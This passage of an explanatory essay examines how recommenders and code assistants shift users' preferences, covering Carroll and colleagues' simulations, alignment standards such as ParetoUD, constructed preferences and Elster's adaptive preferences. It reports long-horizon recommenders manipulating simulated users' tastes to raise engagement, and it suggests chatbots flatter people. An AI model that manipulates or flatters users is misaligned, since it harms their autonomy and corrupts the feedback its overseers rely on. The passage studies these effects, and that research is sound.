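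Without such a rule, both the preferences and their connection to behavior would be unknown, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could then recover the preferences. When they tested their method with a wrong rule, it still estimated preferences about as well as a benchmark that was given how users' preferences really changed. But the wrong rule predicted choices less accurately, which would help a company notice the mistake.

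The flaw in a rule that ignores habit may not show up this way. Suppose the log-odds that the Python developer accepts a dense line are β*v* + *h*, where *v* is the value she places on the line and *h* is her habit of pressing Tab. When her acceptance rate rises from 15% to 30%, the log-odds rise by 0.89. If the rule omits *h*, the company attributes the entire rise to *v* and concludes that her taste has changed. A rule with both terms fits equally well whether the rise comes from taste, habit or any mixture of the two.

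This problem is worse for editors than for recommenders. If a user always picks something from a slate, a general readiness to click adds the same amount to every item and cancels out of the formula. An editor usually shows one suggestion, which the developer accepts or rejects, so a general readiness to accept doesn't cancel out. The company would still need a test, such as randomly varying the quality of suggestions, to separate *v* from *h*.

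### Measuring a shift against natural drift

People's tastes change without recommenders too, so a change alone is not a sign of harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, which they trust not to be especially harmful. These could be the user's initial preferences or what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, natural shifts would be the changes in someone who could see and consider everything available. No such person exists, so they use the changes predicted for a user who gets random recommendations.

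The distance between the two is the extra value that the chosen items have because of the shift:

*D* = Σ E[ *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(safe) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item she picks at step *t* under the recommender being tested, *u*ₜ denotes her predicted preferences under that recommender, and *u*ₜ(safe) denotes the preferences used for comparison. E is the average over the simulated histories.

Suppose the first number stands for documentaries and the second for celebrity gossip, and she picks an item (0.2, 0.8), which is mostly gossip. If the recommender has shifted her tastes to (0, 1), the item is worth 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 to her. With her natural tastes of (0.9, 0.1), it would be worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The difference is 0.54, so about two thirds of her engagement with the item depends on the shift.

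The measure detects a shift in tastes only through the items the user picks. An item (0.5, 0.5) is worth 0.50 under either set of tastes, so a user who picked only such items would have a distance of zero even though her tastes had changed just as much. Differences can also cancel out over time, because an item counts as negative if her natural tastes would value it more than her changed tastes do.

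A code assistant also needs a different definition of "natural", because suggesting random lines of code would be useless. The closest equivalent is probably a holdout group of developers who work without suggestions.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Following an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, these users moved towards preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable for some tastes than for others, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting them towards the more predictable tastes. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

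The table compares a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next pick, with two long-horizon ones, which plan for total engagement over many steps. One of the long-horizon recommenders also had a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. Each figure is the total value of the items users picked, judged by one of three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the picks | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
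|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the ordinary long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The order reverses on engagement alone, so a company that looked only at engagement would choose the ordinary long-horizon recommender, whose recommendations had negative value by users' initial preferences. The penalised recommender avoided this but produced 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon one.

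The penalised recommender scores high partly because the researchers trained it to raise the same sum they used to judge it. The sum also gives equal weight to all three sets of preferences, which is a value judgement that no experiment can confirm.

All the users were simulated. The researchers say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which may not happen in every real setting. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, which might take much more data to learn.

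A real company would have only the learned network to score its systems, and here the network overestimated the worst ones. It gave the ordinary long-horizon recommender a sum of 8.91, when the true value was 6.33. It gave a similar recommender, trained entirely on simulated choices from the network, 7.17 when the true value was 3.36. The network still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, but a company that set a minimum score for release could release a harmful system.

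### Initial, current, natural and reflective preferences

The penalty combines several standards without establishing which is right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare the standards in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They represent a person's preferences as a function that scores a system's actions, and they allow those actions to change the function. They then examine eight notions of alignment, each a different rule for choosing which preferences to use for scoring, and find that every one either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious.

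Judging an assistant by a developer's initial preferences ignores anything she has learned since. It also does not rule out harmful influence, although it seems to protect her from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

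Judging a system by a user's current preferences respects how she feels at each moment, but the system can score well by changing those preferences. Judging it by her natural preferences, the ones she would have developed without the system, allows for ordinary growth. However, the system then gets no credit for improving her judgement beyond what would have happened anyway, which is what a good tutor is meant to do.

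A user's later, reflective preferences are the ones she would use to judge the whole experience in hindsight. People often understand a choice better afterwards, and chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, on people's comparisons of answers they have already read. But if only the final judgment counts, a system can do well by influencing the person who makes it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

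Rewarding a system only for immediate results, as Cursor's simplified acceptance reward does, removes some of its incentives to influence users, but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users trust the site less later, and a system that ignores later effects has no reason to avoid it. This is partly why YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods.

### Two of the eight standards in detail

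The standard that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. It turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If showing nothing scores zero, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

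A more general proof covers cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent and chance plays no part. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. This holds however strongly the person initially objects, because a long enough run of higher scores outweighs any one-off loss.

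Another of the eight standards, ParetoUD, is their own proposal and is much stricter. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, they choose one for which no other passing policy is better by some sets of preferences without being worse by others.

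Suppose a developer now prefers loops but could come to prefer dense lines, and each set of preferences scores four possible assistants as follows.

| What the assistant does | Judged by a taste for loops | Judged by a taste for dense lines |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests only dense lines | −2 | 6 |
| Suggests only loops | 3 | −1 |
| Suggests loops and explains the dense version on request | 1 | 3 |

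ParetoUD selects the last assistant because it is the only one that improves on suggesting nothing when judged by either taste. It is selected even though it might well change her taste. Suggesting only dense lines has the same total score, 4, but it fails because it is worse than suggesting nothing when judged by her present taste.

The rule rejects an option if it fails under any set of preferences the person could reach, including those that only manipulation would produce. If the explanations annoyed her slightly, lowering the score of 1 to −0.1, the only option left would be to suggest nothing. Only inaction passes in Bob's case too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often this conservative, and say that if nothing useful passes, perhaps nobody should build the system.

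Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider ParetoUD too conservative because they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They would permit a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by her final preferences, stays below a set limit. She counts as dissatisfied if she would then prefer some alternative that had been readily available. This test alone would permit converting Bob, who ends up glad of it, so they add other requirements, including limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Their proposal is an untested mathematical sketch, and it leaves open how to measure most of these things.

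Another approach is to ask how a preference formed. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about this process too. They cite Colburn's argument that hidden influence is wrong because it keeps a person from correctly understanding why she wants what she wants. By this test, a developer's preference for dense lines deserves respect if she came to like them after comparing them with loops. It deserves less if she absorbed the style without noticing, as the essay writers absorbed suggested topics.

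This may be why scores alone cannot determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Therapy that someone resists at first and later values might have the same scores as Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues also assumed that the system's designers knew everyone's preferences and how these would change, so even a company that had perfectly separated prior from induced preferences would have to decide which ones to serve.

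### Whether there is a prior taste to recover

All these standards assume that people have definite preferences at each moment. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the risky one.

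It is hard to say which bet these people preferred. Slovic attributes the reversal to how the question is asked, because naming a price draws attention to how much money one could win. When the prizes were things like cinema passes or dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Similarly, a developer might choose a dense line of code when she sees it beside a loop but rate the loop higher when she sees each alone. A company that asked her only to choose, or only to rate, would think it knew which she preferred.

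Economists could not eliminate these reversals with larger stakes or clearer instructions, but they eventually did in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience can therefore make preferences more consistent, and someone who has debugged her own loops for ten years has had plenty of repetition and feedback. The claim that there is no earlier preference to recover is much stronger for beginners.

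Some constructed preferences also fade quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in preference that arose while people made a decision disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They interpret this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the preferences returned to their earlier level, so those people did have fairly stable preferences to return to. The decisions also took only a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of six months of daily suggestions.

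*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) applies the constructed view to shopping assistants. Someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, so asking her how deep she wants it is pointless. The paper's model of such users, CoPref, divides product features into three types. Users can state a preference about some, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks. They need to see examples for others and a technical explanation for the rest.

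In a study with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study counted any written preference, even one the person might soon have abandoned. It did not test whether different examples would have led the same people to different preferences. That question matters most for deciding whether an assistant reveals existing preferences or creates new ones.

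The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark in which language models help simulated CoPref users find clothes, films or books. The assistant talks with the user for up to five turns, then recommends five items, and succeeds if the user picks the right one. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of a user's preferences at the start but only 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples but did not volunteer technical explanations.

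CoPref supports a weaker claim than the casino experiment does. Each simulated user has a hidden target item, which determines what she will prefer about each feature once she learns about it. The assistant can help her discover these preferences but cannot change them. The targets also come from real purchases and ratings, including film ratings from MovieLens, which runs a recommender. If the recommender influenced a rating, CoShop still treats that rating as what the user wanted all along.

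### When people adapt to what is on offer

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the test of justice when the available options may have shaped those wants. His title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so someone who judged outcomes only by whether wants are satisfied would say he loses nothing by going without them. This is the classic argument against assuming that people with no prior taste are well served whenever they are happy with what an assistant gives them.

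A preface to a later edition summarises two objections. The first is that if preferences adapted completely to circumstances, any policy would satisfy them, so satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies. The second is that the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, would still have been better off with them.

Suppose a novice learns Python with an assistant that builds every list in one dense line. After a year, she likes dense lines and accepts nearly all of them. On the constructed view, she had no real preference beforehand, because she did not know enough to have one. A textbook full of loops would also have shaped her taste, and that taste would be no more authentic for coming from a book. On this view, the company should therefore serve the taste she has now.

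Someone who agrees with Elster can accept all of this and still deny that her satisfaction is evidence for dense lines. If she would have been just as happy with loops after a year of seeing them, her acceptances show only that she has adapted. A company that trained its model on those acceptances would seem to confirm whichever style it happened to start with.

Defenders of the constructed view can fairly reply that the novice differs from the fox. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. The novice never longed for loops, and nothing stops her from writing one. She also reads dense lines faster now, so the taste serves her well. If she learned how she had acquired the taste and still endorsed it, overruling her would be hard to justify.

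But she can endorse dense lines with good reason only if she knows the alternative. Those who agree with Elster can therefore ask the company to show her some loops, explain their advantages and let her use them for a while. They can also point to results that do not depend on her taste, such as how quickly she finds an error in each style and whether her colleagues can read her code.

A company could find out how much of such a taste comes from exposure by randomly giving half its novices an assistant that writes dense lines and the other half one that writes loops. After a year, everyone would use the other style for two weeks and then choose between them. If 70% of both groups chose loops, adaptation to the first style could not explain the advantage of loops. If 80% of each group kept their original style, the choice would mostly reflect which assistant they had been given, and the company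 would do better to compare how quickly each group finds errors.
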